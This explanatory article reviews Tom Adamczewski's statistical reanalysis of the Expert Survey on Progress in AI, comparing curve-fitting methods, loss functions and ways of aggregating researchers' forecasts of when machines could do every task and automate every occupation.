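# Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

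## How did the survey turn researchers' answers into a date?

Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) reanalyses the raw answers to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which asks AI researchers when machines will outperform people at everything. In his analysis, the median expert thinks there is a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it will be by 2103.

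The survey's original analysis had produced two other dates from the same answers: a 50% chance by 2047 if the question is about tasks, and by 2116 if it is about occupations. Each researcher gave three numbers. Analysts used a statistical procedure to combine everyone's numbers into a curve and then read the years off it, so a different procedure gives different years.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs ESPAI with academic collaborators. Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were not yet out when she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Adamczewski worked on the 2023 round.

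### The sample and the questions

For that round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. They collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people at those working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. The invitation was vague about the topic, so that people with strong views would have less reason to opt in or out. It offered $50, after a pilot in which paid invitees replied more often.

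The 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey this size. An older review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it also suggests about 10% for mailing lists above 20,000. A more serious worry is that the people who replied might differ from those who did not. AI Impacts reports one such difference that affects the dates: researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied at only 84% of the base rate, and they tended to expect human-level machines sooner (by 11 years in 2023). This makes the survey's dates too late, but by a year at most on a rough calculation.

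Each person got a random subset of the questions, to keep the survey short. Some got the tasks question, which received 1,714 usable answers, and others got the occupations question, which received 774. Because the questions were assigned at random, differences between the two groups of people are unlikely to explain a large gap between their answers.

The tasks question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The occupations question concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases the authors told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think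 feasibility, not adoption." Surgery, for example, would count as automatable once someone could build a robot that did it better and more cheaply than human surgeons, even if no hospital bought one.

The survey introduced the two questions differently. People who got the HLMI question were first told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, the people who got it had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

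Every timing question also came in two forms. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing were given probabilities and answered with a year for each, while those in the fixed-years framing were given years and answered with a probability for each. Each person got the same framing throughout.

Take two invented respondents. Ana gets fixed probabilities: in how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI? She answers 5, 20 and 50. Ben gets fixed years: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? He answers 10%, 30% and 50%. The people are made up but the numbers are real. They are the median answers to the six HLMI questions in Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw data. (For the other milestones Ben's last date would have been 50 years. The 40 got into an earlier round by mistake, and the authors kept it so that the rounds would match.)

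Ana and Ben disagree about 2043: she gives a 50% chance and he gives 30%. Again, the form of the question each of them got was assigned at random. Across the whole 2023 sample, a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away in the fixed-years answers and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities answers. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weight both equally. That is defensible, but it places 2047 between two quite different answers to logically the same question.

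### From three numbers to one curve

Everything that follows uses a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve can never fall, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

The 20% point is the year in which the curve reaches 20% on the vertical axis, and the 50% and 80% points are found the same way. Adamczewski reads these points on the published HLMI curve as 2031, 2047 and 2110. The curve therefore takes 16 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%, a difference that the 2047 date alone doesn't show. The remaining 20% is the probability that HLMI arrives after 2110 or never.

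Before drawing any curves, the authors cleaned the data. They removed answers in which the probability fell over time. They changed "2033" to 10 where the question asked for a number of years. They also replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years, and they report that the choice of this ceiling made no difference to the results.

Then comes the fitting. Each respondent has supplied three points on a CDF and the authors want the whole thing, so they have to decide what happens between the points and beyond them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and have no upper limit. Two numbers pick out a member of the family: the shape k and the scale θ. Its CDF is

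F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ s^(k−1) e^(−s/θ) ds

where t is the number of years from the survey and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent a computer searches for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points, with closeness measured by least squares. For Ana, it minimizes

(F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)².

For Ana, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years is close to the best available fit. That curve gives 10.2%, 50.0% and 88.4% at her three dates, so it matches her answers well. Ben's answers are harder to fit. A shape of 1.25 and a scale of 42 years gives about 13%, 27% and 51%, whereas he said 10%, 30% and 50%. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't match three points exactly, which is one of Adamczewski's complaints about the method.

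AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) next combines the curves by taking the ordinary average of all respondents' probabilities for each year. In 2043, Ana's curve is at 50% and Ben's is at 27%, so the average is 38.5%. The averages for all the years form a new curve, which the paper calls the "aggregate forecast." With only Ana and Ben in the sample, this curve would reach 50% in about 2050.

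The authors average probabilities, not years. Ana's own curve reaches 50% in 2043 and Ben's in about 2062, and 2050 is not the midpoint of those years. Averaging probabilities is more practical because one person who answered "never" would make an average of years later by tens of thousands of years, but adds only one near-zero to the 1,714 probabilities being averaged.

The last step is to find the year when the aggregate crosses 50%, which for HLMI is 2047. This means that the probabilities the 1,714 respondents would give for HLMI by 2047 average 50%. 2047 is not necessarily when the typical researcher expects HLMI, because the average would be 50% whether everyone said 50% or half said 0% and half said 100%.

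### Where the procedure came from, and the dates it gave

The 2023 team took these methods from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In 2016, Grace's team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML conference, and 352 (21%) responded. The team fitted a gamma CDF to each person's answers by least squares and took the mean of the curves. They also used both framings of the question, and noted that an ideal reasoner would treat the two as equivalent but their respondents did not. Because the forecasting literature gave no clear guidance on which framing to trust, they averaged across both. Their headline result was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of FAOL within 122.

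AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported a forecast of 36.6 years from the tasks question (HLMI) before the team had analyzed the FAOL answers. The team warned on the page that this figure was probably lower than an overall estimate would be.

The peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. In it Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, set the three rounds side by side:

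| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (tasks), 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI (tasks), 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL (occupations), 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL (occupations), 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on HLMI / FAOL | 259 / 97 | 461 / 202 | 1,714 / 774 |

The 2016 counts are from before data cleaning. The journal article's running text has 2136 instead of 2138 for FAOL in 2016, which would fit the rounded figure of 120 years in the original paper's abstract.

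In every round, the 50% date for occupations is more than sixty years later than the one for tasks, and the authors say they do not know why. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were only fourteen months apart, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. The HLMI date had moved by just one year in the six years before that.

The second of these does not seem to be a product of the curve fitting. Grace and colleagues also compared the years that people in the two rounds entered for a 50% chance, using only the fixed-probabilities half of the sample and trimming the most extreme answers. HLMI came 12.5 years closer (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and FAOL 37.5 years closer (13 to 62). The FAOL interval is very wide, but neither interval includes zero, so researchers' answers did change. The size of the resulting change in a headline year still depends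 on the procedure.

The journal version came out ten months after Adamczewski's report, which AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had introduced as an improvement on the earlier analysis. It still kept the gamma fit, the mean and the separate results for HLMI and FAOL. There is a reasonable case for keeping them, because the authors had preregistered their 2023 analysis (publicly filed the plan before they had the data), and survey rounds can be meaningfully compared only if they are all analyzed the same way. But keeping them also means that the old dates remain in use. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still gives 2047 as the survey's median estimate for HLMI.

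The analysts had to make four decisions to get from Ana's three numbers to the year 2047. The respondents had no say in these decisions and never saw the curves that the analysts drew through their numbers.

The analysts chose to fit gamma curves and to measure the fit by least squares. They combined the curves by averaging respondents' probabilities at each year, though they could have taken the median instead. They also pooled the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two, but kept the answers about tasks and occupations separate, even though they call those two questions "quite similar."

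The fourth decision is how to show disagreement. The published charts show a random handful of individual curves behind the average, with a 95% confidence band around it. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much the researchers disagree. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, and the survey paper notes that this did not mean opinions had converged. Adamczewski drops the band and shades the range between the 25th and 75th percentile of respondents, which for automation by 2048 runs from a 1% to a 60% chance.

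## Does the curve fitted to each answer change the result?

The choice of curve makes a large difference to some individual forecasts, but the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with other families of curves and least squares with another measure of fit. His objections to the original method still matter because they show how much the analysts added to the respondents' answers.

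### Why fit a curve at all?

Analysts don't need curves to report the answers to a single question in a single framing. They could report that the median respondent in Ben's group gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years. Adamczewski thinks this may even be better, since it adds no assumptions.

The answers are hard to combine. Ana never gave a probability for year 10, and Ben never named a year for 90%. Even within the fixed-years framing, respondents gave a probability for year 40 in the tasks question and year 50 in the occupations question. The calendar years also shift between rounds, because "in 20 years" meant 2042 to someone answering in 2022 and 2043 to someone answering in 2023. A full curve solves these problems by giving every respondent a probability for every year.

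*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey of AI researchers, gives another reason for fitting a curve. Suppose someone thinks an event is very likely by 7 July and it happens on 14 July. The forecast looks bad if we consider only 7 July, although it was nearly right. A curve covers both dates, so we can see that the forecast was close.

### Two adjustable numbers and three answers

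The gamma curve has two parameters, shape and scale. The scale only stretches the curve along the time axis, so the shape alone determines the ratio between the times at which the probability reaches 10% and 50%. Those two times determine both parameters, and therefore also when the probability reaches 90%.

Ana gave 5, 20 and 50 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities. Her 50% year is four times her 10% year, so a gamma curve through both points must have a shape parameter of about 1.5. That curve reaches 90% after about 53 years, which happens to be close to her answer of 50.

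Another invented respondent, Cleo, answers the occupations question with 40, 70 and 200 years. Her first two answers are the medians in the fixed-probabilities framing. Her third is twice the median of 100 years, though at least 15% of respondents said 500 or more. The gamma curve through her first two answers has a shape parameter of about 6.5 and reaches 90% after about 112 years, not 200, so no gamma curve can match all three answers.

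Adamczewski thinks a curve fitted to someone's answers should at least pass through them, though an analyst might override the answers given a strong theoretical reason to expect a particular shape. For example, a normal distribution makes sense for a quantity that is the sum of many small independent contributions. He found no such reason to use the gamma distribution, and the earlier analyses included no justification for it.

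### Squared error or log loss?

If the curve has to miss, the analysts must decide which misses are worst. A loss function is the measure of misfit that the computer minimizes. Write pᵢ for the probability in the respondent's answer and qᵢ for the probability on the fitted curve at the same date. The original analysis used squared error:

L = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Adamczewski argues for log loss, also known as cross-entropy:

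L = −Σ [pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

Squared error penalizes a miss of five percentage points equally everywhere, while log loss penalizes it much more heavily near 0% or 100%, where five points can be the difference between an event that is nearly impossible and one that could realistically happen.

One of his examples is a respondent who gave a 90% chance by 150 years. The fitted gamma curve gives about 99.98%. That is only ten points too high, but it cuts the chance that the event has still not happened from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 7,000. Adamczewski puts the change in odds at 777-fold. (An exact 99.98% would make it 555-fold, so the unrounded figure must be nearer 99.986%.)

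Compare that miss with a more ordinary one, in which someone says 50% and the curve gives 60%. The squared errors are almost identical, at about 0.01 each. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, separates them clearly. For a single answer it is

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.020 for a move from 0.50 to 0.60 and 0.527 for a move from 0.90 to 0.9998, about 26 times as much. Log loss differs from this divergence only by terms that don't depend on the curve, so minimizing either gives the same curve. Adamczewski offers this as an intuitive motivation, not a proof, because the task is to fit a continuous curve to a few points.

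Cleo's answers show what the choice does in practice:

| | Within 40 years | Within 70 years | Within 200 years | Squared error | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | – | – |
| Gamma, least squares | 10% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.010 | 0.38 |
| Gamma, log loss | 17% | 39% | 92% | 0.016 | 0.05 |

Least squares matches two of her answers and misses the last badly. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data. Where the gamma fitted badly, the worst miss was always at the 10% or the 90% point. He informally estimates from a set of example plots that least squares fits more than 15% of the data extremely poorly. Most of the other least-squares curves were close to the log-loss ones.

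Adamczewski's case against least squares is good but not decisive. He ranked the fixed-probabilities fits by log loss when choosing which ones to plot, so he selected his examples using the measure he is defending. Cleo's log-loss curve also reaches 50% after about 85 years, although she said 70, while the least-squares curve gets this almost exactly right. This favors least squares for a survey whose headline is a 50% date, but log loss is better for anyone interested in the early and late ends of the forecast.

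### Curves that pass through every answer

Adamczewski avoids the trade-off by using what he calls "flexible distributions," smooth curves that match any number of points exactly and can have a lower bound, an upper bound, both or neither. They interpolate, or fill in values between known points. He developed them over several years and keeps the mathematical details proprietary. Anyone can try them on the website of his service, MakeDistribution, but there is a charge for accessing the service through software.

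*distfromq*, an open package for the programming language R, shows how this kind of method can work, though its details may differ from his. Between the known points, it draws a monotonic cubic spline, a chain of smooth segments that never turns downward. If someone gives the same year for two different probabilities, the curve jumps at that year. Beyond the outermost points, where it can't interpolate, the package uses the tail of a standard distribution, scaled to fit the two nearest points.

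Matching the answers exactly removes one distortion, but the analyst still has to choose the tails, the parts of the curve outside those answers, and that choice matters a great deal. All of the package's curves for Cleo would pass through 40, 70 and 200 years, but they would reach 99% after about 310 years with a normal tail, 470 with a log-normal tail and 1,400 with a Cauchy tail. At the lower end, a normal tail would give Ana a 4% chance that HLMI had arrived before the survey began, which is why a lower bound is useful.

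A simpler method is to join the points with straight lines. According to *Eliciting subjective real-valued beliefs*, a paper in *Experimental Economics*, this gives the highest-entropy distribution that matches the stated points, which roughly means the one that adds the least extra information.

Adamczewski says he used his own curves because he knew of no other way to match every set of three points. After extensive testing, he concluded that the generalized gamma could not do so even with its three parameters, and he knew of no other three-parameter family that could.

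For half of the survey, however, there are already suitable published families of curves. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, review curves that take the expert's own answers as their parameters. The Myerson distribution (2005) and the Johnson quantile-parameterized distribution (2017) both match a 10%, 50% and 90% triplet exactly. One version of the Johnson distribution has a lower bound, which suits a question about waiting times, and there are R and Python packages for it.

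The fixed-years half is harder to fit because the Myerson and Johnson curves need probabilities that are symmetrical around 50%, and Ben's were 10%, 30% and 50%. Among the curves with an explicit formula in the review by Perepolkin and colleagues, only the metalog can handle asymmetrical probabilities. It uses as many terms as there are points to match, but for some sets of answers the curve turns back on itself, reaching 60% in an earlier year than 50%, and the analyst has to settle for an approximation. The metalog formula also uses the logarithm of the odds, which is undefined for an answer of 0% or 100%.

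Such answers are common. In the fixed-years framing of the occupations question, at least 15% of respondents gave a 0% chance even at 50 years. If someone answers 0% at every date, their answers don't indicate when the curve should start to rise after the last date, so the fitting procedure has to determine the timing. So Adamczewski overlooked good options for one half of the sample, but he was right that no standard three-parameter family could handle all of it.

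### What other people can rerun

The earlier analysis relied on notebooks whose cells had to be run by hand in a specific, undocumented order. Adamczewski replaced them with a Python codebase with automated tests. The public repository, *espai* (username tadamcz), contains both the survey data and the code. A user picks a question, a framing, a family of curves, a loss function and a way of combining respondents, and plots the result. One of the loss functions measures misfit in years instead of probabilities. So far the code covers only the questions about timing.

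The repository also holds a copy of every MakeDistribution response that the analysis needs. Readers can reproduce his charts without paying and can inspect the flexible curves, but they can't see how the service produced them. Fitting flexible curves to new answers would require a paid account. This affects AI Impacts, which plans to use the code for future rounds of the survey. The gamma option doesn't depend on MakeDistribution, and adding one of the published families would also avoid the need for it.

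### Why the combined forecast hardly moves

Adamczewski ran many variations, and none had a dramatic effect. He tried the gamma, Weibull and generalized gamma families, each with squared error and with log loss, as well as his flexible distributions. The choice of loss function barely affected the aggregate curve, and the choice of family mattered only slightly more. He presents these comparisons as charts and does not give the differences in years.

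Adamczewski found it somewhat surprising that the effect on the aggregate was so small, because the bad fits followed a systematic pattern. His tentative explanation is that most fits were acceptable. When he plotted the gaps between answers and fitted curves, several of the distributions looked clearly biased, but in most of them 80% of the gaps were quite close to zero. He says he still does not fully understand the result.

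The effect is small partly because the original method averages probabilities, so a 777-fold error in one person's odds counts as only ten percentage points, divided by the number of respondents. Errors between the data points can be larger. At 100 years, Cleo's least-squares curve is at 83% and her log-loss curve is at 59%, a gap of 24 percentage points. But even if 15% of all curves were wrong by 24 percentage points in the same direction, the average would move by only 3.6 percentage points. On the published HLMI curve, that is a shift of about two years before 2047 and about eight years from 2047 to 2110, when the curve rises more slowly. The real effect should be smaller, since the errors would not all occur at the same date.

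The same calculation suggests that the forecast is least reliable at the far end. Ben's answers stop at 50%, so any curve fitted to them is extrapolating above that point. His gamma curve reaches 90% after about 115 years. A metalog fitted to the logarithm of the years, which keeps them positive, also passes exactly through his three answers but reaches 90% after about 830 years. The public code includes neither the metalog nor the Johnson distribution, so the finding that the choice of distribution family barely matters applies only to the families Adamczewski tested.

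Evidence from the 2019 survey is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues used 289 researchers' forecasts of when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They compared two methods based on gamma curves against LOESS, a smoothing technique that assumes no family of curves. Their aggregate gave a 50% chance by 2060, and that date varied little with the method, though the steepness of the curve varied more. A gamma curve must eventually reach 100%, even for someone who thinks the event may never happen. They suspected that this made their main curve too steep, and advised caution about its far end.

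If an ESPAI respondent answered 10 years, 50 years and "never," the best-fitting gamma curve would pass 99% in under 300 years, even with "never" entered as 100 million years. This matters more for Adamczewski's summary than for the original, because he reports an 80% date and the original headline goes no higher than 50%.

Adamczewski rates the numerical impact of flexible distributions as "minimal" and his confidence that they are an improvement as "high." Both ratings are reasonable, since the curves represent people's answers more faithfully but barely change the combined forecast. So small an improvement in the forecast hardly justifies relying on a proprietary method. A gamma curve fitted with log loss would give nearly the same aggregate, and anyone could apply it to the next round for free.

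## Does it matter how the individual forecasts are combined?

The method of combining forecasts affects the result far more than the choice of curves fitted to them. The original analysis took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. He rates the numerical impact of this change as "high" and his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low." He chose the median for a convenient mathematical property, and the evidence on whether it makes forecasts more accurate is mixed.

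### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Once every respondent has a full curve, an analyst can combine the curves vertically or horizontally. To combine them vertically, the analyst picks a year and combines the probabilities that people give for it, such as Ana's 50% and Ben's 27% for 2043. To combine them horizontally, the analyst picks a probability and combines the years in which people's curves reach it, such as Ana's 2043 and Ben's 2062 for a 50% chance.

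Averaging years works badly with these data. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. Answers can't be below zero but have no upper limit, and the survey team had entered "never" as 100 million years. If half of the 774 people who answered the occupations question got this framing, three answers of "never" would bring the mean to about 775,000 years, so about three people probably account for nearly all of the mean. For HLMI, the mean was about 1,310 years and the median was 20.

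Müller and Bostrom's earlier expert survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), had a milder version of this problem. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, but the mean was 2081.

A geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, would reduce the influence of the huge answers. But Adamczewski says it has numerical and conceptual problems of its own when applied to years. The median was the only method he could get to work for combining years.

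### Mean or median?

Suppose five respondents put the chance of full automation by some early year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 31.6% and the median is 5%. For a much later year, they say 10%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%, so the mean is 74.8% and the median is 95%.

Two people who expect automation soon raise the mean in the early year, and one skeptic lowers it in the late year. The median would be the same if the skeptic had said 60% instead of 10%, because it depends only on the middle answer. Between the two years the median rises by 90 percentage points and the mean by only 43, so the median forecast puts much more probability on automation arriving in that period.

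The real data follow this pattern. Adamczewski compared the two methods for HLMI, FAOL and the four named occupations. In every case, the median started below the mean and later overtook it, giving a more concentrated forecast.

The early part of the pattern is already visible in the raw fixed-years answers, before anyone fits a curve:

| Chance that it happens | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
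| HLMI within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

The gap is modest for HLMI after the first decade, but for FAOL within 20 years the mean is six times the median.

The fitted FAOL curves show why. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. By 2200, the median is above the mean. Most respondents are nearly certain that FAOL will have happened by 2500, but enough others doubt it to keep the mean well below the median. The HLMI answers are less skewed and never split into two clusters.

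Some of this polarization probably comes from how the survey asked the question. At most 15% of respondents in the fixed-years framing gave FAOL more than a 60% chance within 50 years, while at least 15% in the fixed-probabilities framing said it would be 90% likely within 35 years. The cluster near 100% in 2080 must therefore contain disproportionately many people who got the fixed-probabilities framing. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that "purists" might call expert opinion undefined or unstable rather than say that experts disagree.

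The median and the mean both have problems when forecasts form two clusters. If 51 people say 2% and 49 say 98%, the median is 2% and the mean is 49%. If two people then switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98% while the mean rises only to 51%. The mean is more stable, but no one gave a forecast close to it.

### The geometric mean of odds

Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p), so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. To combine n forecasts, the analyst multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result.

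Adamczewski illustrates the appeal of the geometric mean of odds with two pairs of forecasts. For 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops tenfold, to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%.

The method fails when someone answers 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the product zero, so the combined forecast is 0% whatever everyone else answers. A single 100% has infinite odds and makes the combined forecast 100%. If the group contains both, the result is undefined. In nearly every year, many of the fitted ESPAI curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Computers add a bias, because they can store a number as small as 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to 1. Better software could fix the rounding, but many respondents entered 0% or 100% themselves.

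One way around this is to clip the answers (statisticians call it winsorizing), for example by treating everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%. The result then depends heavily on the limits, as the five invented respondents show:

| Method | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 31.6% | 74.8% |
| Median | 5% | 95% |
| Geometric mean of odds, no clipping | 14.6% | 100% |
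| Geometric mean of odds, clipped at 1% and 99% | 14.6% | 89.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds, clipped at 10% and 90% | 31.0% | 74.0% |

Adamczewski considers the choice of limits too subjective for a headline result, but he used clipping to examine the mean. For both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean of probabilities was roughly the same as the geometric mean of odds with probabilities clipped to between 10% and 90%, as in the table. He finds this level of clipping extreme. Half the respondents had to say when the probability would reach 10% and 90%, so it would be odd to consider those probabilities too extreme to trust.

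That counts against the mean only if the geometric mean of odds is the right standard, which is disputed. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the geometric mean of odds is inconsistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. The ordinary mean gives each event a third. One commenter replied that an analyst could rescale the results to add up to 100%. The essayist objected that the forecast for one event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

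The median does worse on this test. It gives each event 25%, for a total of 75%. In a survey about dates, the median chance of automation by 2040 and the median chance of automation during the 2040s therefore need not add up to the median chance by 2050.

The essay also argues that the ordinary mean is exactly right when one expert is reliable and nobody knows which. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so one careless person can move the average log odds by any amount.

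In the discussion below the essay, one commenter described a simulation in which experts watch the same evidence accumulate but stop at different, random times. Those who watch for longer know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The commenter also cited the record of the forecasting site Metaculus, where both the median and the average of log odds consistently beat the mean of probabilities on yes-or-no questions. Another commenter imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, so the mean is about 1 in 100 and a ticket looks like a bargain. Someone replied that the mean is a bad choice when a few people are known to be completely wrong, but that sometimes the outlier is the person who has looked up the answer, and nobody can tell which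 case it is from the numbers alone.

It is hard to argue that the more extreme ESPAI respondents know more. Only 7.6% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Metaculus also scores its forecasters, which gives them a reason to avoid careless answers near 0% or 100%. ESPAI respondents had no such incentive. The Metaculus record is still the most direct evidence in this debate that a median can beat a mean, though its forecasters differ from ESPAI respondents.

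### Why the median gives the same answer in both directions

Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether he combines probabilities or years. He suspected that this was a theorem, perhaps with some exceptions, and asked readers for a proof or a counterexample. Hora and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, had already shown that the two methods are equivalent "under certain conditions."

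The proof is short when the number of respondents is odd. Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that respondent i gives for year t, and let Qᵢ(p) be the first year in which that respondent's curve reaches probability p. Because the curve never falls,

Fᵢ(t) ≥ p exactly when Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.

A respondent gives at least a 50% chance by 2060 exactly when their 50% year is 2060 or earlier. The median probability for year t is at least p when more than half of the respondents give at least p. Those same respondents have a year for p no later than t, so the median year for p is also no later than t. The vertical median therefore reaches p in the year that the horizontal median gives.

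This argument depends only on the order of the answers, so it also works for odds. With an odd number of people, the median of the odds is the odds of the median probability. An analyst who uses the median can therefore avoid the dispute about which scale to average on.

With an even number of respondents, the median is usually defined as the average of the two middle answers, so the vertical and horizontal medians can differ. For two people, the median is the mean. The vertical median of Ana's and Ben's curves reaches 50% in about 2050, while the horizontal median is halfway between 2043 and 2062, or about 2052. In a sample of hundreds, the two middle answers are usually so close together that the difference hardly matters.

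*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) extends the result to every direction between vertical and horizontal, again for an odd number of forecasts.

This spares the analyst a difficult choice, but it isn't evidence that the median is more accurate. It also doesn't mean that the median curve is any one person's forecast, since the middle respondent for 2040 may not be the middle respondent for 2100.

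### How the methods perform on other forecasts

Hora and colleagues also found that if the experts are independent and well calibrated, the median of their probabilities is better calibrated than the mean. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Averaging the probabilities of such experts produces a forecast that is too spread out. According to Taylor and Meng, the median is also too spread out, but less so.

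ESPAI respondents meet neither condition. They read the same papers and follow the same news, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. They also can't all be well calibrated, because the two framings produced such different dates for HLMI. Grace and colleagues see signs that their respondents "are not accurate forecasters" across the survey's range of questions.

If individual experts are overconfident, the extra spread from averaging probabilities may help correct for this. Most research on this question compares averaging probabilities with averaging years (or quantities such as prices), which statisticians call averaging quantiles. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) proved that both averages have the same mean but that averaging quantiles always gives a narrower forecast. Averaging quantiles did better on forecasts of economic growth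 and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both when the average of probabilities was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) reached the opposite conclusion with a larger collection of topics. He used 49 studies in which 530 experts had also answered 580 questions with known answers. At the 5% level, he could reject the hypothesis of statistical accuracy in 28 of the studies for the average of quantiles, but in only two for the average of probabilities.

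Cooke attributes the problem to the fact that averaging quantiles can hide disagreement. Suppose one expert is certain that automation will arrive in the 2030s, another is certain of the 2060s and a third of the 2090s. Averaging their quantiles produces a forecast that falls entirely within the 2060s, as if they all agreed. Averaging their probabilities instead gives each of the three decades a one-third chance.

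Cooke didn't test the median, but in this example it also puts all the probability in the 2060s, so his warning applies to it too. His data also cast doubt on the assumption that experts are well calibrated. Only 140 of the 530 experts individually passed the test of statistical accuracy at the same 5% threshold.

Taylor and Meng average forecasts along a slanted line between vertical and horizontal, using past forecasts and outcomes to find the best angle. They tested this on forecasts of Covid deaths, economic indicators and electricity prices, where outcomes arrive regularly. Nobody can choose the angle this way for full automation, because there are no past outcomes.

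Whether the median or the mean is better depends partly on what the summary is for. The median describes opinion in the field reasonably well, because it isn't sensitive to how extreme the outliers are. For planning, the mean seems safer, because it keeps more of the uncertainty that the disagreement reveals. But the evidence for that is indirect, and the Metaculus record supports the median.

### Have the survey's past forecasts settled it?

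ESPAI also asks about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a top-forty song, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. Levermore (2023) checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey and judged that 10 had happened by February 2023, compared with about 9 implied by the researchers' forecasts. The forecasts' Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, was 0.21. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. Making every forecast 1.5 times later or sooner gave a worse score.

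This is mildly encouraging about the researchers' forecasts, but it doesn't compare the mean with the median, because Levermore used only the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. He also rounded down between the stated points instead of drawing a curve. If the median answers for a milestone were 3 years for a 10% chance and 10 years for a 50% chance, he counted the forecast as 10% when scoring it between those dates.

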